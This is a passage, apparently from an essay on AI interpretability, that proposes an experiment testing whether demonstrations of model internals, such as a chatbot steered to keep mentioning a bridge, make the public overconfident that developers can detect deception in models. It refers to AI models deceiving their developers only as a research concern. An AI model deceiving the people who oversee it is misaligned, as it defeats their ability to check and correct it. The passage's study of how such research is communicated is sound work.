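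Neither experiment involved a demonstration of a model's internals, and a person who plays with a chatbot that keeps bringing up a bridge may well become more aware of how strange these systems are. Researchers could test the effect of such demonstrations with a fairly simple experiment. They could show one group the demonstration, another the demonstration with its main caveats, and a third nothing, then ask everyone how well developers can detect deception in a model. If the first group became more confident than the evidence warrants and the second did not, publishing the caveats alongside the demonstration would prevent much of the harm.
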